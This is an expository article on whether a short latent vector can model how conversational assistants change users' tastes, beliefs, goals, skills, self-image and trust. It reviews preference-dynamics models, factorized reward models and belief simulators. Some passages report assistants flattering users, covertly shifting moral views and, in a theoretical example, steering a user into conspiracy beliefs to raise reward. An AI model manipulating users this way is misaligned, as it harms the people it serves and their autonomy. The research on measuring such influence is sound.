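# Whether a low-dimensional latent state can represent a user talking to a conversational assistant

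## What a taste vector is, and what an assistant can change in a person

A recommender system is software that picks items such as films, songs, news stories or products for a person. Mathematical models of these systems usually describe the person with a short list of numbers, each measuring how much the person likes one feature of the items. Some of these models represent the system's influence as changes in those numbers. A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude influences its users through language, and it can change more than their tastes. Predicting or limiting that influence requires some description of the person, so it matters whether a short list of numbers can still represent these changes.

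Suppose a hospital receptionist asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula to sort out the shift rota, and the assistant writes one that works. She then mentions an argument with her manager about the rota. The assistant tells her that the manager's version violates the legal rules on rest breaks, that she was right to object, and that someone as good with numbers as she is could retrain as a data analyst. She ends the conversation after twenty minutes.

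Five things about her may have changed. A belief is something she takes to be true, with more or less confidence, and she now thinks the rota is illegal. A goal is an outcome she is trying to bring about, and changing careers may now be one. A skill is something she can do without help. If she pasted the formula in without reading it, her skill is probably weaker than if she had spent an evening working it out by trial and error. Her self-image is her own account of her character, abilities and conduct, and she may now think that she is good with figures and did nothing wrong in the row. Trust is her readiness to act on the assistant's advice without checking it.

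### Evidence that conversations change these things

Since late 2025 researchers have measured all five, with varying rigour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured belief and trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for one of the answers. Some participants had an assistant that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. The assistants therefore changed people's beliefs with or without feedback, but trust came to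 depend on accuracy only when people could check the answers. People also tended to rely on the assistant heavily at first and less after seeing evidence of error, which suggests that they bring much of their trust with them.

Goals are harder to define, because psychologists also treat a person's values as goals that hold across many situations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and forbade recommendations, while a comparison group read fixed AI-written considerations. Relative to the comparison group, the conversations shifted people's stated priorities from obligations to others towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, but the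 difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma.

Deliberate persuasion had longer-lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot whose hidden task was to shift the rating. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved shifted in the same direction only weakly and inconsistently. The sample is small. The chatbot also always argued low ratings up and high ratings down, and repeated ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, so drift might explain the change. Teng and colleagues say that further checks rule this out, but their control scenarios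 alone could not, because the average rating there was near the middle of the scale from the start.

An assistant can also change how hard a person works at a goal without changing the goal itself. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), the best-supported explanation for people's progress was that they felt accountable to the chatbot, rather than that it had led them to goals closer to their own motives.

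The evidence on skill is more direct. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave a random half of 52 programmers a chat assistant for two tasks with a software library that was new to them, then tested everyone without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, programmers given the assistant scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. Shen and Tamkin found six ways of using the assistant, with mean scores from 24% to 86%, and the programmers who asked for explanations or kept working through the concepts themselves did well. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles: people who requested help did worse once it was gone. However, those participants chose when to ask, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people who asked for help and those who didn't.

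Talking to an assistant can also change how people see themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues found that people's descriptions of their own personality shifted towards the traits a chatbot displayed after they had personal conversations with it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one scale point more in the right.

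### From items to a taste vector

The recommender model represents each item as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Suppose films differ only in how much comedy and how much history they contain. A pure comedy then has the item vector (1, 0), and a pure history film has (0, 1). Each user also has a vector, called the taste vector, in which each number is how much she likes one feature. A user with the taste vector (0.6, 0.8) likes comedy and likes history somewhat more. A negative number would mean dislike.

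Her affinity for a film is her predicted liking for it. It is usually computed as a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Her affinity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for the comedy and 0.8 for the history film. The dimension of the vector is how many numbers it holds, here two. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a news reader with one number, between −1 and 1, that places the reader between two opposed positions. *From Recency Bias to Stable Convergence* (2026) uses 60 numbers, one per lifestyle tag, for a matchmaking service that adjusts each user's vector after every swipe.

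In the matchmaking case the designers chose the tags, but other systems learn their features from data. One method, matrix factorisation, takes the ratings that many users gave to many items and searches for user vectors and item vectors whose dot products reproduce those ratings. The taste vector is then a latent state in the full sense, because it consists of unobserved quantities that summarise a user's past for predicting what comes next. Its numbers have no labels, and more than one set of them can fit the same ratings.

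An affinity is a score, and people do not always pick the item with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. For the user above, the history film scores 0.2 higher than the comedy, so the rule gives it a 55% chance. Modellers often multiply the difference by a constant that sets how closely choices follow scores. With a constant of 5, the chance rises to 73%. Developers of assistants use the same rule to learn from people's choices between two answers. A factorized reward model adapts it to individuals by scoring each answer as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions, with different weights for each user.

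### How the vector moves

Nothing so far lets the user change. Most recommenders work this way: as Lankireddy and colleagues point out, matrix factorisation presupposes one fixed table of what every user thinks of every item. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, dropped that assumption and let each recommendation move the taste vector. Write p for the taste vector, q for the vector of the recommended item and η for the step size, a positive number that sets how impressionable the user is. The rule has two parts:

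1. Add η × (p · q) × q to p, where p · q is the affinity.
2. Divide the result by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so that the new taste vector again has length one.

In this rule, the size of the affinity sets how far the taste vector moves, and its sign sets the direction. A liked item moves the vector towards itself, a disliked item moves it away, and an item to which the user is indifferent has no effect. Psychologists call the underlying idea biased assimilation. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from mathematical work on how opinions polarise, and their reasoning assumes that people follow it.

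For example, the recommender shows the comedy (1, 0) to the user with taste (0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.5. Her affinity is 0.6, so the first part of the update adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first number and gives (0.9, 0.8). Dividing by that vector's length, about 1.20, gives a new taste of about (0.75, 0.66). She now prefers comedy, and under the Bradley-Terry rule with the constant of 5, her chance of picking the history film has dropped from 73% to about 40%. If she had started at (−0.6, 0.8), disliking comedy, the same film would have increased her dislike, moving her to about (−0.75, 0.66).

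If the recommender keeps showing her comedies, the ratio of the second number to the first shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time, and after five films the vector is about (0.98, 0.17). Dean and Morgenstern prove that the vector moves toward the repeated item from any starting point with a positive affinity. A designer who cares only about affinity therefore just needs to find one item the user mildly likes and repeat it. The total shortfall from perfect affinity stays below a fixed bound however many times the item is repeated.

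*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rule with rules for three psychological effects. Under mere exposure, the vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the user sees. Under operant conditioning, it moves towards items that beat her recent average and away from items that fall below it. Under hedonic adaptation, it drifts back to a personal baseline whatever the recommender shows. The user is still a vector with the same number of dimensions under all three rules. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that these rules fit data from real systems well. They also point out that their models let preferences evolve but never form, since the user has a liking for every item from the start, including items she has never encountered. If the receptionist had never thought of becoming an analyst before that evening,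 her new goal is a preference that formed during the conversation.

### What a state has to do

A model that follows a person through time has to keep some information about the past. That information is a sufficient state if it predicts the quantities of interest as well as the full history would, under every action the assistant might take. The full history is trivially sufficient. Dean and Morgenstern note that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions, usually takes this approach to recommendation, defining the state as the user together with everything that has passed between user and system.

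Shorter states can do as well if the model is right. Under the Dean and Morgenstern rule with a fixed step size, the current taste vector is sufficient for predicting affinities, because the next vector depends only on the current one and the recommended item. Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become less impressionable with time, for whom the state must also include a count of past recommendations. To model operant conditioning, the state needs a running average of past ratings, and to model hedonic adaptation, it needs the baseline vector. These additions are small, but they make the state sufficient only for predicting what a user likes. A state that is sufficient for film ratings may be worthless for predicting whether the receptionist can write her next formula alone.

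A modeller may want to use a state for three purposes. The first is to predict the user's choices in circumstances like those in the data. The second is to predict how she will respond to a new intervention, such as an argument she has not heard or the removal of the assistant. The third is to help judge whether a change was good for her. A state that serves the first purpose may not serve the other two.

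The experiments of Jones and colleagues show how the first two can differ. Suppose a modeller saw only the conversations without feedback and summed up each participant as someone who follows a wrong assistant about half the time. That summary would work for more conversations of that kind, but it would fail once participants were shown the correct answers, because reliance on the wrong assistant was then 21%. Recommender research has a similar problem. Curmei and colleagues cite several studies in which a system's score on stored data poorly predicted its performance in use, and one suspected cause is that the models leave out the system's effect on its users.

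Skill is a starker example. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted work while only one of them is learning. A state fitted to that work may predict both programmers' submissions equally well but fail to predict how each would do in a supervised contest that forbids AI. The study follows 10,419 users of a programming-contest site and links their records to the entry lists of two such contests. Yao finds patterns consistent with the contests admitting those who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it in place of practice. The records are observational, so they cannot prove that how people used AI caused the difference.

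For the third job, Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding a recommender for keeping a user's tastes where they were, because they found affinity too easy to maximise. They measure this by the dot product of the current and original taste vectors. The film viewer scores 0.98 after one comedy and 0.73 after five. This is a sensible guard against manipulation, but it measures only how far her tastes have moved. Being talked out of a conspiracy theory could lower the score as much as being talked into one, and a user who took up history after a good course would count as a failure.

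The usual measures of a recommender's success do no better. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender designed to keep pushing a user's tastes in the direction they last moved. Compared with a standard method, it raised both the user's ratings and the variety of what they consumed, which designers normally want, by changing what the user liked.

A judgement about the person needs other information. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, includes instructions for labelling cases in which an assistant distorted someone's values. Labellers must find evidence in the conversation that the user attributes the shift or the regret to the assistant, and must consider whether the new position feels foreign to the user or genuinely refines commitments she already held. For the receptionist, we would also want to know whether the rota was illegal, and whether she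 would still want to retrain after hearing the case against it.

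## The case that a few numbers are enough

Developers who personalise assistants usually want to predict which of two answers the receptionist would prefer, and then give her answers of that kind. This is a narrower aim than judging whether a conversation did her good, and many of them think a short vector is enough for it. According to *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), the field has settled on collecting each user's choices between pairs of answers and fitting a model of the user's preferences to them. A popular choice is the factorized reward model, which combines scoring functions shared by all users according to each user's own weights. These weights are a taste vector for answers instead of films.

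The older practice is to train a single reward model, which scores answers, for all users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A developer who cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer and disappoint 49% of them, or alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Training a separate model for each user would avoid this, but each user would have to choose between answers far more times than most people are willing to. A factorized model learns the scoring functions from many people and only the weights from the individual.

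### How PReF works

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a factorized reward model called PReF on the assumption that "user preferences lie in a low-dimensional space". For a prompt x and an answer y, the score for one user is

score = λ₁ × φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ × φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J × φ_J(x, y)

Each φ is one of the shared scoring functions, and each λ is one of this user's weights. J is the number of functions, so it is also the dimension of the user's weight vector. A neural network takes the prompt and the answer as input and computes all J scores at once.

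Suppose one function measures conciseness and another measures warmth, and the receptionist's weights are 1.2 and 0.5. A terse answer scores 0.9 for conciseness and 0.2 for warmth, so its total for her is 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.18. A chattier answer scores 0.3 and 0.8, for a total of 0.76. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the difference of 0.42 gives her a 60% chance of choosing the terse answer. A colleague who dislikes conciseness, with weights of −0.4 and 1.0, would choose it 30% of the time.

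At first the developer knows neither the functions nor the weights. Training begins with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell holds 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. If the model is right, each cell is a random outcome whose probability depends on only J numbers for the user and J numbers for the pair.

PReF estimates those numbers with a singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table into a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. Each pattern has one number for every row and one for every column. PReF keeps the first J patterns, using the row numbers as the users' provisional weights and the column numbers as provisional values for how far the two answers in a pair differ on each scoring function. A table of 84 users and 100 pairs has 8,400 cells, while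 eight patterns need only 8 × (84 + 100) = 1,472 numbers. The neural network then learns to reproduce the column numbers from the text of the answers, so it can also score answers nobody has judged.

The decomposition treats the 0s and 1s as if they were probabilities, so its results are only a starting point. Training then adjusts the weights and the network together to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the choices people made. Training from a random start is unstable, and repeated runs ended with quite different accuracy. Starting from the decomposition makes training more stable, as does a penalty on large weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues added partly because many combinations of weights and functions fit the same choices.

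For a new user, PReF freezes the scoring functions and estimates only her weights, using ordinary logistic regression, which avoids the instability of the earlier search. To choose each question, PReF finds the combination of weights that her choices so far leave most uncertain, then offers her two answers that differ mainly along that combination. If the receptionist has already picked several short answers over long ones, her weight on conciseness is fairly clear, so a better next question would offer two answers of equal length, one warm and one cool. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

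The assistant can use the weights without being retrained. For example, it can write several candidate answers and present the one that scores highest for this user.

### What PReF achieved

Most of the results come from simulated users. For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes of an answer, such as length, formality and humour, each with two opposite traits. They had GPT-4o play 84 users, each of whom liked two of the traits. The other dataset starts from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged assistants' answers. PReF needs several users to judge the same pair of answers, which PRISM's participants did not do. So Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o choose for each participant, based on that person's self-description, which produced about 110,000 simulated choices.

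After ten answers from a new simulated user, a language model acting as judge preferred PReF's personalised responses to the original model's in 83% of comparisons on Attributes and 80.2% on PRISM. The PRISM participants had also written instructions telling an assistant how to behave. Responses that followed those instructions won only 61.9% of the time, so on this test personalising with a few inferred numbers worked better than following the users' written instructions. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of scoring functions on PRISM, with 40 answers from each user, and found little gain beyond six.

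They then tested the method on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, though their breakdown of the results covers 25. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version revised to suit the volunteer. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. PReF had learned its scoring functions entirely from the simulated users of Attributes, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people at all.

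The experiment doesn't show how much of the 67% was due to personalisation. The volunteers compared revised answers with unrevised ones, and some revisions may have been better for everybody. A comparison with answers chosen using another volunteer's weights would have separated the two effects. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues think this may be because their functions covered so few attributes. All seven attributes also concern the manner of an answer, so PReF could learn that the receptionist likes warm answers without representing anything about what she believes or can do.

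### Weights that sum to one, and weights with a margin of error

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar model more directly from recommender research, where modellers fill in a table of users and items from scattered comparisons. There are far too many possible answers to list in a table, so LoRe replaces the item columns with a function that computes scores from text. In the version they tested, an existing reward model turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns a handful of weighted sums of these numbers as the shared scoring functions. For a new user, it keeps these functions fixed and fits only her weights on them.

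LoRe's weights cannot be negative, and each user's must sum to one. The receptionist's might be 0.7 on conciseness and 0.3 on warmth. The weights are therefore easy to read as shares, and there is one fewer to estimate. But a feature can never count against an answer, so the model cannot represent the colleague whose weight on conciseness is −0.4 unless it learns another function that rewards length. LoRe's published accuracy figures are unreliable because of a bug in its data preparation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) corrected the bug and found no reliable gain from personal weights.

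Both models represent each user with a single best estimate, however little data they have about her. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents her as a distribution with a centre and a spread. Each of her past choices yields an estimate, and the method averages these, giving more weight to the precise ones. Suppose that, on one dimension, one choice gives an estimate of 0.8 with a variance of 0.1, and another gives 0.2 with a variance of 0.4. The first gets four times as much weight, so the combined estimate is 0.68, with a variance of 0.08. More choices shrink the spread further. The shared scoring functions also have centres and spreads, and the user's weight on each function depends on how closely her distribution matches that function's.

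The method also makes more cautious predictions when the scoring functions disagree. Say two functions each get half of the receptionist's weight. One scores the first answer 3 points above the second, and the other scores it 1 point below. The average lead is 1 point, so the Bradley-Terry rule would predict that she picks the first answer 73% of the time. Variational reward factorization shrinks the lead to allow for the disagreement and predicts 65%.

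On PRISM this model predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for one model shared by all users. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from about 8 percentage points to 3. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users with very diverse preferences, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.3%. Bose and colleagues explain that these simulated users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models. A factorized model therefore already has the right form for them, so the smaller gain on PRISM is the better guide to real people.

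### Dimensions that people can read and edit

The numbers in these vectors have no names, which makes it hard for a user to notice or correct a mistake about her. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the related problem that two options usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them does not reveal which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes and probably did not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. People know this without thinking, but the standard model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

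Their method prompts a language model for plausible reasons to choose each option in pairs from some domain, then condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and from these comparisons the method learns to compute an option's scores from its text. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth and humour. For moral dilemmas, they include moral integrity, social harmony and adherence to tradition, which are closer to a person's goals than the length or formality of an answer is.

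Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each participant made 20 choices, and the model described each participant with ten numbers. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as accurately as the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between options.

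After each choice, some participants also saw three plain-language guesses about their preferences and could correct them. For dilemmas, letting people accept or remove each guess added another 4.5 points of accuracy, and letting them re-rate each guess on a five-step scale added 2.3. For films, re-rating added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing guesses added nothing. The film participants still preferred the profile that included their edits, so a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts their choices better.

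### Why so few numbers might be enough

The practical argument for short vectors is that developers have very little data on each user. Lee and colleagues note that the average PRISM participant had 5.7 conversations. A model with hundreds of personal numbers could fit such a small sample perfectly and still predict the next choice badly. A model with only a handful is less likely to treat chance choices as preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns good starting weights from earlier users, so a new user's few choices only have to adjust them.

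Barreto and colleagues tested this argument with a model much like PReF. They created artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new rater, their model predicted about 70% of the rater's other choices. More flexible networks did poorly, probably because ten choices were too few to set all the numbers specific to each rater. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices as examples, did no better than chance, though far stronger language models have since replaced both. The test also favoured a model that uses weighted sums, because the raters chose by adding up their likes and dislikes.

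Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on the model's error. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters grows, even if each makes only one choice, but it stays above zero if the number of raters is fixed, however many choices each makes. This supports learning the scoring functions from as many people as possible, which suits companies with millions of users and little data on most of them.

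However, scarce data limits how many numbers a developer can estimate, but it doesn't determine how many are needed to represent a person. A user who talks to an assistant every day for a year provides much more evidence than 15 comparisons, and the best length for her vector may grow with that evidence. A short vector will still be enough only if people also resemble one another in what they care about.

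In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) offer evidence that a few categories can describe most of the reasons people prefer one chatbot answer to another. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and asked GPT-4o why the visitor might have preferred the winning answer. This produced 4,469 different preferences. They then grouped similar ones and found that 21 categories, such as clarity, accuracy and humour, covered more than 89% of them. When 50 people looked at a sample of the choices and picked likely reasons from a list, they chose "other" only about 8% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the result to the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use to summarise many differences between people.

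The data don't fully support the comparison. Personality researchers measure how the same individuals differ across many questions, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues grouped the likely reasons behind separate choices and did not follow any visitor from one choice to the next. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices and thoroughness in 39%. If nearly everyone wants clear answers, clarity belongs in the shared part of the model, and a personal weight for it would add little. The study shows that a short vocabulary covers most of the reasons people have for preferring an answer, which the view requires, but it does not show how many personal numbers would capture the differences between users.

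### Adding trust or a belief to the vector

A vector can also hold quantities that are not tastes. A modeller could add two numbers to the receptionist's two weights, one for her trust in the assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one for her confidence that the rota is illegal. The result might be (1.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9). The vector needs to include only the beliefs whose changes the modeller wants to predict. Barreto and colleagues list ease of extension as an advantage of their model, because a developer can add hand-made scoring functions for agreed standards such as safety or factuality. But a weight on factuality is still a taste, since it measures how much the receptionist values factual answers, whereas trust needs a rule for how it rises and falls.

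Engineers who study people working with machines already use such rules. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) models a supervisor's trust as depending on its own past values and on how well the machine performs, with different responses to good and bad performance. In a simple rule of this kind, a success might close a tenth of the gap between her trust and 1, while a failure might remove three tenths of her trust. Trust of 0.6 would then rise to 0.64 after a success and drop to 0.42 after a failure. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a person working with a robot using a strategy that changes quickly and a belief that changes slowly. So there is no mathematical obstacle to representing trust or a belief as a coordinate.

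Developers fit factorized reward models to a user's choices between answers, and the models assume that she doesn't change while making them. PReF estimates her weights from a sum over all her choices, so reordering her 15 choices would give the same weights. The same is true of LoRe and variational reward factorization, whose designers leave changing preferences to future work. If the receptionist began to distrust the assistant halfway through, these models would treat her later choices as noise, or average them with the earlier ones.

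Even tastes change for some users. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) used records of real users' activity to follow 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a category of content. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%.

Some recent models let the vector change over time, but they have mostly learned from artificial changes. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives each user one vector for lasting preferences and another for the current session, and updates both during the conversation. A language model played all the users in its tests. *PREFER* (2026) adjusts a user's weights after each interaction. When its designers gradually shifted a simulated user's interest from one aspect of product reviews to another, the estimated weights followed with a lag. *HorizonBench* (2026) defines its users by a short list of preferences that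 can change between conversations. By design, nothing else in the history affects which answers they like. Such tests can show whether a model detects a change, but not how a conversation affects a real person's trust, since the designers decided in advance how the users would change.

That requires repeated observations of the same people and a record of what happened in between. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses such data. On each trial, a person either lets a robot make a delivery alone or takes over, and the data include the difficulty of the delivery, its outcome and the robot's response to any failure. The model uses the sequence of trials to estimate how likely each combination of events is to move the person between high and low trust. A comparable record for the receptionist would cover many conversations and show which of the assistant's formulas she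 checked, which were wrong, and how the assistant responded when she found out.

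## The case for separate records of beliefs, goals, skills and trust

A modeller can add a number for trust to the receptionist's taste vector, but that number needs its own update rule. A film she likes moves her tastes towards similar films. Her trust in the assistant should drop when one of its formulas scrambles the rota, whether or not she liked the answer. Her confidence that the rota is illegal should depend on what she learns about the law, and her skill with spreadsheets should depend on how much she practises. A model with all these rules has a structured state, with separate, labelled parts for her beliefs, goals, skills, trust and self-image. Such a state may hold no more numbers than a vector does, but each number has a fixed meaning and its own causes of change.

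The main argument for a structured state is that it should predict better when something new happens. Suppose the next formula fails and she spends an hour repairing it. Her trust probably falls and her skill probably rises, while her belief about the rota changes only if it came from the assistant. A rule that updates the whole vector by how much she liked the answer gives no reason to expect this pattern, and the pattern would not appear in data from weeks when every formula worked.

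Some developers already train assistants on simulated users built this way, instead of recruiting people. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, give each simulated user separate beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. A classifier sorts the assistant's messages into attempts to influence, requests for information and social talk. Any message can change the user's emotions, but only an attempt to influence can change its beliefs, desires and intentions. The simulated user can therefore accept an argument without deciding to act on it. Ma and colleagues warn that if training treats acceptance as a decision to act, the assistant may learn to press for action too soon.

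*ARGUS* (2026) stores goals separately, as a stack of tasks. The simulated user attends to the top task while the others wait underneath. If the receptionist broke off to discuss the argument with her manager, that discussion would go on top of the unfinished spreadsheet. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates slow-changing information, such as values and the user's attitude to the assistant, from passing moods and concerns. A third part of the record tracks unresolved goals and the history of trust.

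These designs don't show that real people have such parts. Wang and colleagues describe their fields as control variables for the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind. They used the record to write better training examples, and assistants trained on those examples improved by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on a benchmark of following users' preferences. But the trained assistants had no access to the record, so an assistant may not need to keep one.

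### A person whose standards can change

A more general framework comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. It consists of possible situations, possible actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the assistant's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The rule for what happens next becomes

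T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The assistant's action a turns situation s and the person's cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′ with some probability. The assistant can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then scores seeing more of them at 100. If the assistant maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will leave him alone over two steps, for a total of 20 against 0, but convert him over three, for a total of 100 against 30.

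Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana, although the two models are mathematically identical. This supports keeping labelled parts in the state, which would record that Bob has acquired new beliefs while Diana has more energy. Someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

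However, Carroll and colleagues don't specify what θ contains, so it could be a taste vector of two numbers. They chose the broad term because current methods of learning rewards from feedback mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases, and because people disagree about the boundaries between these. They think modeling beliefs separately is important, but expect that separating preferences from everything else would be very hard.

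To compare their framework with existing training methods, they assume that the recorded situation s is expressive enough to determine θ uniquely. For a recommender, s might be a user's whole history of likes and comments, which they think could reveal much of her cognitive state. For the receptionist, a transcript that ends with a working formula would not meet this assumption if it didn't show whether she understood the formula. They also assume that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way, so that a developer can learn from many users how the state changes. Their sketch of how to do this groups people by cognitive state and learns a reward function for each group, so the developer must already be able to observe the cognitive state.

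### PersuasionTrace

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) models beliefs in detail and compares the model with people. On its platform, PersuasionTrace, a participant rates her agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues for the other side, usually over four turns, and she rates the claim again after each message. In 84 conversations about whether social media makes people stupid, about half the participants hardly changed their ratings. The others shifted sharply toward GPT-5's side at first, then partly back, and ended an average of 44 points closer to it than they began.

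Moore and colleagues store their simulated person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by arrows in which the probability of each statement depends on the statements whose arrows point to it. For each of 27 claims, a language model proposed four beliefs that might explain why people accept or reject the claim, and drew arrows between them. For the claim about social media, these included the beliefs that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans and that digital literacy programmes offset the harm. A second language model supplied the probabilities by estimating how likely a random American adult was to hold each combination of beliefs. After Moore and colleagues removed arrows without a clear effect and beliefs that no longer led to the claim, the networks had an average of 3.45 beliefs each.

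Suppose the claim is that the receptionist should retrain as a data analyst, and the network contains one supporting belief, that she is good with numbers. She gives that belief a probability of 50%. The claim has a probability of 70% if the belief is true and 20% if it is false, so her agreement with the claim is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. The simulator handles each message from the persuader in three steps:

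1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. It scores each one for direction, from 0 (against the persuader's goal) to 1 (for it), for relevance to each belief, and for its use of logic, emotion and authority.
2. Each argument changes the odds of the beliefs it concerns, and the network recalculates the probability of the claim.
3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply from her new beliefs.

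The second step uses this rule:

push = (force ÷ 3) × relevance × 2 × (direction − 0.5)

An argument has more force when its style suits the simulated person, who may respond to logic, emotion or authority. A positive push of size p multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + p, and a negative push of the same size divides them by 1 + p, so an equally strong counterargument exactly undoes an argument. If the assistant praises the receptionist's skill with numbers, with a force of 0.9, a relevance of 1 and a direction of 0.9, the push is 0.24. The odds of her belief that she is good with numbers rise from 1 to 1.24, a probability of about 55%, and her agreement that she should retrain rises from 45% to 48%. Four such arguments would bring her agreement about retraining to 55%.

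Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two others. One was an ordinary language model instructed to play the participant and report its agreement. The other also had the network's beliefs in its prompt but updated them without the rule.

| Test by Moore and colleagues | Bayesian network | Plain language model | Language model shown the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100, as judged by GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
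| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement when the persuader only restates its position | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |
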